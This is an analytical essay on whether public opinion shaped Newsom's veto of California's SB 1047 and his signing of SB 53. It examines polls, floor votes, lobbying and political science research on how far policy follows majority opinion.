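The closest thing to a poll on SB 53 is Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), which covers 866 likely primary voters in California's 23rd congressional district, nine in ten of them reached by text message. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned the poll in May 2026. The district's Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, had written a federal bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models.

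Public Policy Polling told voters that Obernolte's bill would "weaken or water down" California laws against the worst dangers of AI, including "massive loss to human life" and biological and chemical weapons. It then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. Of those polled, 56% said keep them, 16% said weaken them and 29% were not sure. SB 53 fits the description better than any other California law, but the firm did not name any law or say what the laws required of companies.

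The question is about as one-sided as the Chamber's 2024 question, but in the opposite direction. It leaves out the usual argument for federal rules, that companies should not have to follow different laws in every state. It also describes SB 53 generously, since the law requires companies to explain how they manage the risk of mass death but sets no limit on that risk. Even with this favorable wording, 56% of respondents sided with the laws' supporters.

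The district is more conservative than California as a whole. In the sample, 55% had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 41% were Republicans and 35% were Democrats. Even if every Democrat wanted to keep the laws, almost a third of the other respondents must have wanted to as well for the total to reach 56%. Support for such laws therefore crossed party lines, at least when they were described this way.

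The firm asked about two other subjects in the same way, which allows a rough comparison.

| Subject | Against Obernolte's position | For it | Not sure | Less likely to back a candidate who voted for or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening laws on AI's most dangerous harms | 56% | 16% | 29% | 43% |
| Weakening laws that protect children from chatbots | 58% | 17% | 25% | 53% |
| Faster data center permits without local input | 60% | 14% | 26% | 56% |

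Opinion on the policies was similar, but catastrophic risk had the weakest effect on how people said they would vote. Of those polled, 23% said a candidate's vote to weaken AI guardrails would make no difference to them, compared with 15% for the chatbot laws and 13% for data centers. People are poor judges of what will change their vote, and every question was loaded, so the size of these gaps means little. The order fits Ball's view that the public had more immediate worries than the ones SB 53 addressed.

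The client's press release overstated the results. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 43% would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening "those California laws". The question actually asked about a candidate who voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails", which is harder to defend, and did not mention California laws. The press release also called Obernolte's AI agenda "underwater" but left out that 42% of the same voters had a favourable opinion of him and 29% an unfavourable one.

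In April 2026, DHM Research, which describes itself as nonpartisan, put the underlying dispute more fairly. It asked Californians to choose between having their state lead on AI regulation, even if its rules differed from federal ones, and having national rules to avoid a patchwork. Of the 500 respondents, 42% chose the state, 38% chose national rules and 20% were unsure. The *DHM California Pulse Survey* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, but the margin for the difference between those two answers is almost eight points, so the state's four-point lead could easily be chance.

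In the summer of 2024, AIPI and Bold Decision had found large leads in opposite directions. When each option came with its main drawback or advantage, Californians were nearly evenly divided. Opinion may also have changed in the meantime, since AI had become a much bigger political issue by 2026 (Walters 2026, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*).

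In May 2026 Newsom also opened a state consultation on AI to every resident, and in October his office announced the results in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for its safe use. The participants chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of Californians. But their demand for accountability is closer to SB 1047, which would have imposed large fines for violations that caused harm, than to SB 53, the disclosure law that the announcement lists among Newsom's achievements.

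## What the record of the veto and the signing shows

Pollsters had published more than half a dozen surveys about SB 1047 by the time Newsom vetoed it, but none that named SB 53 by the time he signed it a year later. His letters explaining the two decisions don't mention polls or what voters wanted. The omission is weak evidence that public opinion didn't influence him, because governors usually defend a decision on its merits whatever their motives. The votes, the lobbying and the differences between the two years are more useful evidence.

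### The floor votes

| Vote | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first vote | 32–1 on 21 May | 37–0 on 28 May |
| Assembly | 48–16 on 28 August | 59–7 on 12 September |
| Senate, final text | 30–9 on 29 August | 29–8 on 13 September |

These are the final counts in FastDemocracy's histories of SB 1047 and SB 53. Other sources give different figures because Assembly members can add or change votes after the first count. The American Prospect reported an early tally of 41–9 for SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten gives 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. For SB 53, a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) gives a preliminary Assembly count of 45–7.

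A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so SB 1047 had exactly enough at that early count. Members who voted later knew it would pass, and they split evenly, seven for and seven against. On SB 53, all 14 later votes were in favor. Another 15 members never voted on SB 1047, which has the same effect as voting no but is easier to explain to the bill's supporters and opponents.

SB 53, the weaker bill, did no better in the Senate than SB 1047, with almost identical votes on the final texts. The unanimous Senate vote in May 2025 was on an earlier version of SB 53, which FastDemocracy's *CalCompute* (2025) lists under the title "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers".

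The final Senate votes on both bills appear to have followed party lines. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records the same 29–8 split as on SB 53 for bills that weekend about campaign finance, transit funding, changes of name and gender, and workers' rights. If the same eight senators opposed all of these, they probably voted against SB 53 because they were Republicans, not because of anything in the bill. The nine votes against SB 1047 also match the number of Republican senators in August 2024. Yet of the AIPI polls that broke down results by party, the two closest to that vote found 57% and 53% of Republican voters in favour of the bill.

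Opposition to SB 1047 grew in the Legislature while the polls showed a steady lead for it. No committee member voted against the bill before July. The Assembly's judiciary committee then passed it 9–1, and the appropriations committee passed it 11–3. Different people sit on each committee, so these votes don't show anyone changing their mind. But the Senate voted on the bill twice, and the votes against it rose from one to nine, even though Wiener had softened the text between the two votes in response to what Bustamante calls industry advice.

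The polls are also unlikely to explain the bill's early success. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 while David Binder Research was still interviewing voters for the first known poll on it.

### What Newsom wrote and said

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and would have held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wrote that any such law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

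Newsom used the word "public" seven times in the letter. He wrote about protecting the public, keeping it safe and advancing the public good, but never about what the public thought of the bill.

Newsom also drew little from the Chamber of Commerce's poll. The Chamber told voters that SB 1047 would crush small startups, while Newsom objected that the bill left out smaller models. Half the voters in that poll preferred federal policy to state policy, but Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He and the Chamber did share a general worry about holding back innovation.

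Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that he was concerned about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. This was the main argument against SB 1047 in the poll by AIPI and Ball, who had finished their interviews three days before he spoke. Only 25% of voters in the poll opposed the bill after reading this argument.

When Newsom announced the veto, he appealed to experts. He said in an emailed statement that he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes Li as a vocal opponent of SB 1047 whose own AI startup had raised $230 million.

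In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* a year later, Newsom (2025) again relied on experts. He credited the report he had commissioned after the veto with providing "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and he asked the Legislature to align the law with any federal standards that were at least as strong. He came closest to mentioning public opinion when he expressed hope that Californians would have "greater confidence" in how companies develop AI. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor likewise promised that the law would build public trust. Both documents present public confidence as an intended result of the law rather than a reason for passing it.

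Newsom's signing of SB 53 makes his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 harder to accept at face value. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for most of its duties, so it does even less about small models. Its duties do not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. Newsom had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but the fines in SB 53 are far smaller than those in SB 1047.

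Newsom could have accepted the threshold in SB 53 for innocent reasons. A badly aimed threshold does less damage when it triggers only duties to publish documents and report incidents, and by 2025 he had the expert study he had said was missing. The federal situation was also different, since in 2024 he had pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, and in 2025 he wrote of "the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". Still, the threshold was his most detailed objection to SB 1047, and it did not stop him from signing SB 53. The weight of the duties, or who objected to them, probably mattered more.

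Wiener complained at the time that Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. In 2025 he thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". A governor who has helped shape a bill is much less likely to veto it, so this change in procedure may partly explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

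### How each side used the polls

Both sides timed their polls to the next decision. As the Assembly prepared to vote in late August, the Chamber placed its 28% result in Politico's California newsletter, and AIPI released its 70% result. The American Prospect noted that the newsletter also mentioned polling that contradicted the Chamber's. Legislators who read it would have learned that the two sides disagreed about what voters wanted, but not why.

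In September, supporters used Economic Security Project Action's national poll to appeal to Newsom. Brice cited the poll in an article on the day of the veto, reporting that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. Her article did not mention the Chamber's poll or the one Ball had helped write.

After the veto, the bill's supporters used the polls to argue that Newsom had defied the public. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the decision exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". She blamed the technology industry's money and said the "vast majority of Californians" wanted their leaders to prioritise AI safety. Senator Scott Wiener's office added, in background notes to the same press release, that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill, but it did not mention the Chamber's result. In his own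 statement, Wiener cited no polls and relied on the bill's expert backers and the industry's admissions about risk.

Hardly anyone mentioned public opinion when SB 53 became law. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits "a multi-year campaign of advocacy" by Wiener and the bill's sponsors. Encode, another sponsor, had helped organise a letter from more than 20 groups urging Newsom to sign. The passage from the letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* compares AI with social media and does not mention voters. Campaigners have an obvious reason to cite majorities mostly when they lose, because a majority makes a defeat look illegitimate.

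### Calls, petitions and lobbyists

SB 1047's sponsors said that over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September 2024 and that more than 7,000 people signed a petition organised by Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies. These are the campaign's own figures, and some of the callers and signers may have lived outside California.

Four thousand calls in a month is a lot for a bill about the safety tests of a few AI companies, but it is a tiny share of California's electorate of about 22 million registered voters. Even if every caller was a Californian who called only once, roughly one voter in 5,500 called. Callers and petitioners together made up one voter in 2,000, assuming nobody did both. The joint poll had found 62% in favour, which would be more than 13 million people if registered voters as a whole felt the same way, but almost none of them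 expressed their support in a way the governor could see.

No figures are available for calls against SB 1047 or for calls about other controversial bills that month, so nobody can tell whether Newsom's staff would have thought 4,000 calls unusual.

The bill's opponents were fewer but had much better access to Newsom. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby for a veto, according to The American Prospect. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in 2020, in breach of the state's own Covid rules. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom for its first formal lobbying effort in California. Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly also lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, as Astral Codex Ten noted.

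Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill, in a letter dated 15 August, before the Assembly had voted. Nancy Pelosi opposed it publicly the next day. Lovely calculated in The American Prospect that the first three signers, who all represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in groups that opposed the bill. That total, which includes donations by those firms' employees, shows how close the three were to the industry. It isn't evidence that the money decided their position, since politicians from Silicon Valley would have reasons to side with its main employers anyway.

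The bill's supporters, like the industry, had organised interests on their side, including the service workers' and actors' unions, more than a hundred Hollywood figures and Elon Musk. Newsom could therefore have pleased powerful people by signing the bill as well as by vetoing it. The pressure to sign came less from the public itself than from an alliance of unions, celebrities and advocacy groups that said the public was behind them.

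### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The two years make a natural comparison because Newsom was governor in both, Wiener wrote both bills, and the subject was the same.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for making AI companies test for safety | 77% (David Binder Research, May) | 77% (Klaus and colleagues, June–July) |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
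| Anthropic | Said benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without endorsing the bill | Endorsed it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the law "a positive step" when Newsom signed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for companies that follow certain federal or EU rules to count as compliant |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed |
| Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature |

Nobody asked Californians the same question in both years, so the first row is only an approximation. It is consistent with AIPI's October 2023 poll, in which 74% of respondents thought companies should have to test and certify powerful models. All three questions favored regulation, but if public opinion had moved sharply between 2023 and 2025, the results should still have shown some of the change.

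Public opinion stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain why the outcome changed. The bill's content and the industry's attitude did change, both as one would expect if companies' objections had been decisive in 2024. Transformer noted that Newsom's expert group, which included Li, had recommended much of what he had just vetoed but avoided any serious discussion of legal liability. Liability was also the main thing missing from SB 53. With the threat of large penalties gone, Anthropic endorsed the bill and Meta could accept it.

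The industry did not get everything it wanted. Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of the Chamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, all of which KQED lists among the bill's opponents. OpenAI had written to him in August 2025, asking that California treat companies as complying with its rules if they signed up to the European Union's code of practice or to a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom's signing message mentions a federal route for reporting incidents, which is much narrower than what OpenAI requested.

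### Three explanations of the part opinion played

**Opinion did not matter.** SB 1047 led by 37 to 42 points in the fairer polls, and Newsom still vetoed it. He signed SB 53, to which large AI companies objected less. The explanation from Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, was that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", a remark Transformer quotes from the Sacramento Bee.

We could conclude that public opinion had no effect only if we knew that Newsom would have acted the same way had most voters opposed both bills. The veto of SB 1047 shows only that public support was not enough. Vetoes aren't rare. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom rejected nearly 16% of the bills the Legislature passed in 2024, and that he sometimes blocks bills because powerful interests oppose them. SB 1047 could have been one of those even if public support had counted in its favour.

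**Opinion mattered indirectly.** On this view, broad support helped SB 1047 through the Legislature and made it politically risky for Newsom to reject AI regulation altogether, so he set up the expert group and later signed a milder law. Good evidence would include legislators citing the polls when they explained their votes, more support for the bill among members whose districts most favored it, or advice from Newsom's staff to offer something alongside a veto to soften it.

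There is little evidence for the part about the Legislature. The Senate's largest majority came before the polls, opposition rose after them, and the final votes split along party lines more than public opinion did. Wiener's amendments in August also went against the majorities in AIPI's poll that month. Legislators may still have guessed, without a poll, that voters would like an AI safety bill. Political scientists use the term *latent opinion* for the view politicians expect voters to form if an issue becomes prominent. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because such guesses leave little record.

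There is better evidence for what happened after the veto. In his veto letter, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, promised to work on new legislation, and pointed to more than a dozen other AI bills he had just signed (17, by Brice's count). He could have returned the bill with a sentence or two, so the fuller explanation suggests he expected some people to object. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces SB 53 back through the expert group to the veto, so the link between the two decisions is well documented.

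It is much less clear whether fear of voters created that link. Astral Codex Ten thought Newsom had signed the other bills to "appear strong on AI", but this is the guess of an angry supporter of SB 1047. His behaviour would also make sense if he wanted to placate Wiener, the unions and the Hollywood campaigners, or sincerely thought some regulation was necessary. He may also have set up the expert group mainly to buy time, as governors often do.

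In 2025 Newsom had another reason to care about public opinion. Term limits prevented him from running for governor again, but he was a likely candidate for president in 2028. Before he decided on SB 53, Transformer suggested that signing it could help him nationally because most Democrats did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves. This was a journalist's reading of his incentives, and the same article noted that his need for donations from the technology industry gave him a reason not to sign. SB 53 let him appeal to both voters and the industry, since he could call it the country's first frontier AI safety law while Anthropic and Meta praised it.

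**It is not known whether Newsom thought the polls were unreliable.** No public statement by him or his staff about the SB 1047 polls has come to light, and nobody has reported that he commissioned one of his own. He would have had grounds for doubt, since results ranged from 28% to 77% and depended heavily on wording. When he vetoed the bill, he did not cite the Chamber's poll, which showed opponents ahead by 18 points, as he could have if he thought it was accurate. He also did not say that voters had never heard of the bill, which would have been a fair reason to dismiss all the polls.

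Newsom could also have accepted that a majority supported SB 1047 but decided that few of them would hold a veto against him. Even AIPI's July poll gave that judgement some support, since a third of respondents were unsure whether he should sign and nearly half said a legislator's support for the bill would not affect their vote. For a politician, this is a safer reason to ignore a poll than doubts about its wording, because it holds even if the poll is right.

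Of the three, indirect influence after the veto fits the most facts: the veto letter endorsed the bill's purpose, an expert group was announced the same day, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. But it fits them partly because it would have been compatible with nearly any outcome except Newsom rejecting SB 53 too.

Two decisions by one governor cannot show whether public opinion mattered, especially since the bill, the companies' positions, the federal government's approach, Wiener's working relationship with Newsom and Newsom's own prospects all changed between them. On the same weekend that it passed SB 53, the Senate voted 28 to 9 for a third bill, SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. Newsom vetoed SB 7 a month later, which is another reason to read little into the pattern.

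Records from the governor's office, especially counts of calls for and against each bill, staff memos and any private polls, would do more to clarify whether public opinion mattered than further argument about motives. They may never become public, since California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence. Researchers who study how much majority opinion affects policy have therefore mostly compared hundreds or thousands of policies at once to see how often the popular ones become law.

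## When majorities get their way: studies of opinion and policy

Popular proposals often fail, and social scientists had explanations for this long before SB 1047. Three of the best known concern who organises, who pays attention, and what politicians fear might happen if more people paid attention.

### Why a few companies can out-organise millions of voters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that because people benefit from a law whether or not they helped to pass it, each has a reason to leave the work to others. The temptation is stronger in a large group, where each member's share of the benefit is small and one person's effort makes almost no difference.

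Suppose a law is worth b to someone, an effort to pass it costs her c, and the effort raises the chance of success by p. If she considers only her own interests, she will act when

p × b > c

In an invented example, SB 1047 is worth $100 to each Californian, a call to the governor takes $5 worth of time, and each call raises the chance of a signature by one in 100,000. A caller would give up $5 worth of time for an expected gain of a tenth of a cent. A company that expects the bill to cost it $10 million could pay a lobbyist $100,000 to raise the chance of a veto by two percentage points. This would save the company $200,000 on average, so it would hire the lobbyist. None of California's 39 million residents would call, even though together they would have $3.9 billion at stake, far more than the companies.

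Olson's theory therefore predicts plenty of lobbying against SB 1047 and very few calls for it, which is roughly what happened. It explains the bill's sponsors less well, since they were organised and active. Olson allowed for groups that already exist for another reason, as the unions did. But advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund depend more on donors who care about the cause, and a few such donors can pay for a campaign on behalf of millions of people who would never join one.

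In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Many people pay | A few pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people benefit** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **A few benefit** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

SB 1047 would have made a handful of developers pay for a small reduction in everyone's risk of disaster. Wilson thought such laws could pass, but usually only when an "entrepreneur", meaning a skilled politician or campaigner, roused the public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. The standard example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s. Wiener was a capable entrepreneur in this sense, but while Nader could point to real crash victims, Wiener had no AI disaster to point to.

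Wilson's scheme predicts that SB 1047 would struggle and that SB 53 would face less opposition, because its lower costs gave companies less reason to fight it. The scheme doesn't explain how SB 1047 passed both chambers of the Legislature before the governor vetoed it.

### Technical issues that few voters follow

Pepper Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, emphasized public attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that matters greatly to managers but interests few other people. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed this to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' deference, and expressly not to campaign donations. He contrasted takeover rules with executive pay, which does anger voters.

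In the last chapter of the book, "Business Power and Democratic Politics", Culpepper (2010) sums up the argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Expertise is a large part of the reason. Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen explain in "Quiet Politics and the Power of Business" that governments need companies' knowledge to understand complex and technical subjects.

SB 1047 was technical, with computing thresholds and rules for fine-tuning, but it was not exactly quiet, since Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and more than a hundred Hollywood figures took sides. Culpepper (2021) writes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, however, that voters have influence "only when governments think voters are paying attention". A quarrel among celebrities and investors does not meet that condition if the governor thinks the public is ignoring it.

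The theory therefore predicts the veto. It also suggests examining the opponents' access to Newsom and whose expertise he trusted, as well as the donations that SB 1047's angrier supporters blamed. Culpepper argued that handing a question to an expert committee favours business, because companies appoint or employ many of the experts. This applies only partly to the group Newsom set up after the veto. Its members were mostly academics, although one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had her own AI company.

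SB 53 fits Culpepper's later work better than his book. By 2021 he thought individual companies were becoming more important in politics than business associations, and that governments could play divided companies off against one another. His example was the British government's reform of the banks after the financial crisis, when each bank ended up fighting for itself. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta accepted it, while the California Chamber of Commerce kept opposing it and lost.

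The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the national Chamber of Commerce, a separate organisation, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The journal's explanation is that the causes that unite business are often prominent ones, on which politicians worry about voters. California's two bills show the opposite pattern, since the industry was more united in 2024, when it won, than in 2025. That would make sense if SB 1047 united the industry without becoming prominent among voters.

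### Voters who might start paying attention

R. Douglas Arnold thought politicians were more cautious than this. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), he argued that legislators may fear even voters they never hear from, because people who are not paying attention now could be by the next election, once a rival or a journalist tells them what happened.

Arnold set three conditions for blame. Voters have to notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and connect that action to a particular politician. A veto easily meets the third condition because one named person signs it. The first was harder to meet with SB 1047. If the bill had become law and prevented a disaster, nobody would have noticed, and without the bill there might be no disaster anyway. In August 2024, AIPI tried to meet all three conditions in advance with a headline about voters blaming Newsom for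 an AI catastrophe.

The Chamber could make a similar argument against signing. A large company's move to Texas would be easy to notice, and a rival could blame the governor who had signed the bill. A politician who feared both kinds of blame would avoid the more burdensome bill but still want to say he had done something about AI. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signing of SB 53 fit that description.

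A theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can cite either voters' fear of disaster or their fear of losing jobs, whichever fits the outcome. But Arnold and Culpepper differ on one point that can be checked. If Newsom had believed that voters weren't watching and never would be, he would have had little need to defend his veto at length or promise another bill, so the letter in which he did both is slight evidence for Arnold's view.

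### How often policy matches the majority

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips tested how well American states turn public opinion into policy. They covered 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. Few pollsters survey every state on every issue, so Lax and Phillips used national polls to estimate how opinion varied with people's characteristics and where they lived, then applied the estimates to each state's population.

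They found that states where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it. Yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, no better than chance. The two results are compatible. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another want a law, and only the second state has it, policy is following opinion, but the majority in the first state still doesn't have the law it wants.

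Gun laws are an extreme case. *Loaded Chambers* (Donohue, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all twelve states where at least 90% of people support universal background checks have adopted them, but only eight of the 36 states with support between 80% and 90% have. It calls this and similar patterns "unequivocal evidence" that organised interests drive gun policy rather than voters. That is too strong, because adoption rises from 22% of states to all of them as support rises, which one would also expect if voters mattered.

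Support may also be less firm than the polls suggest. When gun background checks went to a public vote in 2016, after campaigns by both sides, Maine rejected them by about 52% to 48%, and Nevada approved them by less than a point. No campaign over SB 1047 had reached most voters when polling found 62% support for it.

Lax and Phillips found that states followed opinion more closely on salient issues. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, confirmed with newer data that majorities often don't get the policies they want, but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. SB 1047 had a lopsided majority, at least in the fairer polls, but it was not a prominent issue.

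Not everyone finds that salience helps. In a student thesis, Persano compared public opinion with policies that states enacted between 2018 and 2022, and found that some technical, less visible policies matched majority opinion better than abortion and gun laws did. Her examples include renewable energy mandates, but also the expansion of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), which drew loud argument for years. A few such policies can't overturn the larger studies, but they do show that policy can match majority opinion on issues that get little attention.

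All of these studies rely on polls to establish what the majority wanted. John Matsusaka (2025) used elections instead. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed, so the result shows what voters in each district thought of it. According to an earlier draft, Matsusaka (2024), the data cover 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 laws in nine states. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time.

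That is better than chance, but one vote in three still went against the majority. Opponents had also disliked these laws enough to gather signatures against them, so legislators may do better on less controversial ones. California allows such referendums, but only on enacted laws, so SB 1047's supporters could not use one against a veto. They would have had to write their own ballot initiative and pay for the signatures and the campaign.

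### Average citizens, the affluent and organised groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose opinions influence policy when people disagree. They collected 1,779 survey questions on national policy from 1981 to 2002. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded which interest groups were for and against it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

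In a single statistical model that included all three, the affluent and the interest groups had substantial influence. The average American had "only a minuscule, near-zero, statistically non-significant impact", as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*.

Their simpler figures are more useful for SB 1047. Policy changes with narrow majority support happened about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support happened about 43% of the time. American government has many points at which a proposal can fail, so even very popular changes usually fail. These are federal figures from decades ago, and a California bill that has already passed both chambers has much better odds. Still, they suggest that a popular bill's failure needs no special explanation.

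The claim of near-zero influence has held up less well. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that the affluent and the average citizen mostly want the same things. When two groups' opinions move together, it is hard to estimate which group politicians followed, and Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's model tended to underestimate the average citizen's influence. Gilens and Page published a response to the simulation behind his argument, which they considered the most novel part of his paper.

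In 2017 three other political scientists, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

Peter Enns had made a similar point in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation*, arguing that policy matched the wishes of middle-income Americans about as often as those of the affluent. In a reply that Enns quotes in *Reconsidering the Middle*, Gilens wrote that there was "not enough coincidence" to leave middle-income Americans satisfied. Both accept that people in the middle often get what they want because the affluent want it too, but they disagree about how often this happens and how much it should worry anyone.

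Enns's 2026 paper *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* traces Gilens's original finding of almost no influence to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which income groups differed. Some were more popular with the affluent and others less so, and Enns argues that mixing the two hid the effect of everyone else's opinion.

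Invented figures show how this can happen.

| Type of proposal | Middle-income support | Affluent support | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent are keener | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent are keener | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The affluent are less keen | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The affluent are less keen | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each type of proposal, 20 points more support from the middle goes with a ten-point rise in the share that become law. But when the types are combined, 30% of proposals become law whether the middle's support is 30%, 50% or 70%.

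But affluent support alone also predicts every result in the table. Proposals succeed 20% of the time when 30% of the affluent are in favour, 30% when half are, and 40% when 70% are. Lawmakers who listened only to the affluent would produce exactly these numbers. Simpson's paradox can therefore undermine the evidence that the middle has no influence without proving that it has any.

The statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on how much the correction changes, and published their exchange as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026). In it, Enns accepts that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent want them more than other people do, but doubts that this amounts to an advantage. He stresses that surveys like these provide little information about the truly rich, who he agrees probably have more influence. But he sees strong evidence that policy responds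 to the public as a whole. Morris, a data journalist, reports that in Enns's analysis Congress responds to the public at least as strongly as to organised groups.

The argument over income matters little for SB 1047, because the bill didn't obviously divide rich from poor. Even the well-paid tech workers in AIPI's July 2024 poll favoured it, though that group was small. The finding about interest groups is more relevant, but unions and advocacy groups supported the bill while companies opposed it, so counting the groups on each side would not have predicted the veto with any confidence.

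### What happens when legislators hear from voters

Experiments can separate politicians who follow public opinion from those who happen to agree with it, which studies of past policies can't easily do. In 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special summer session of the state's legislature to consider his spending proposals. Before the votes, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011).

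Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow opinion more closely than they do but lack the information to do so. The effect may have been larger than they thought, because some of the other half may have heard the results from colleagues. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, allowed for this and estimated a total effect twice as large. His estimate depends on assumptions about who shared information with whom, so it deserves less confidence than the original comparison.

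Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, later offered 2,346 legislators access to an online summary of their constituents' opinions. In the first of two experiments, 11% looked at it, and in the second, 2.3% did. Those who looked were no better at judging local opinion than before. The New Mexico legislators, by contrast, received figures for their own district on proposals they were about to vote on. Perhaps politicians use polling only when it reaches them as they are making a decision.

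By that standard, SB 1047's campaigners timed their polls well. But New Mexico's legislators got one set of numbers from academics with no stake in the result, while California's legislators got figures of 28% and 70%, within days of each other, from organisations that wanted opposite outcomes. The easiest response to two contradictory polls is to disregard both, but no experiment has tested how politicians respond.

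Phone calls from constituents also have some effect on how legislators vote. In 2011, Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole worked with a health group campaigning for an anti-bullying law in Michigan. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and offered to connect supporters directly to their legislator. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and that 65 calls worked no better than 22.

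Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from voters so rarely that a handful of calls is enough to influence them. He expects smaller effects on more prominent and partisan issues. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed this experiment, an earlier one by Bergan and some weaker evidence, and concluded that messages probably work but that none of the evidence is strong. It estimated that changing the outcome of a vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. Swaying one member is much easier than changing a result, since most votes aren't close.

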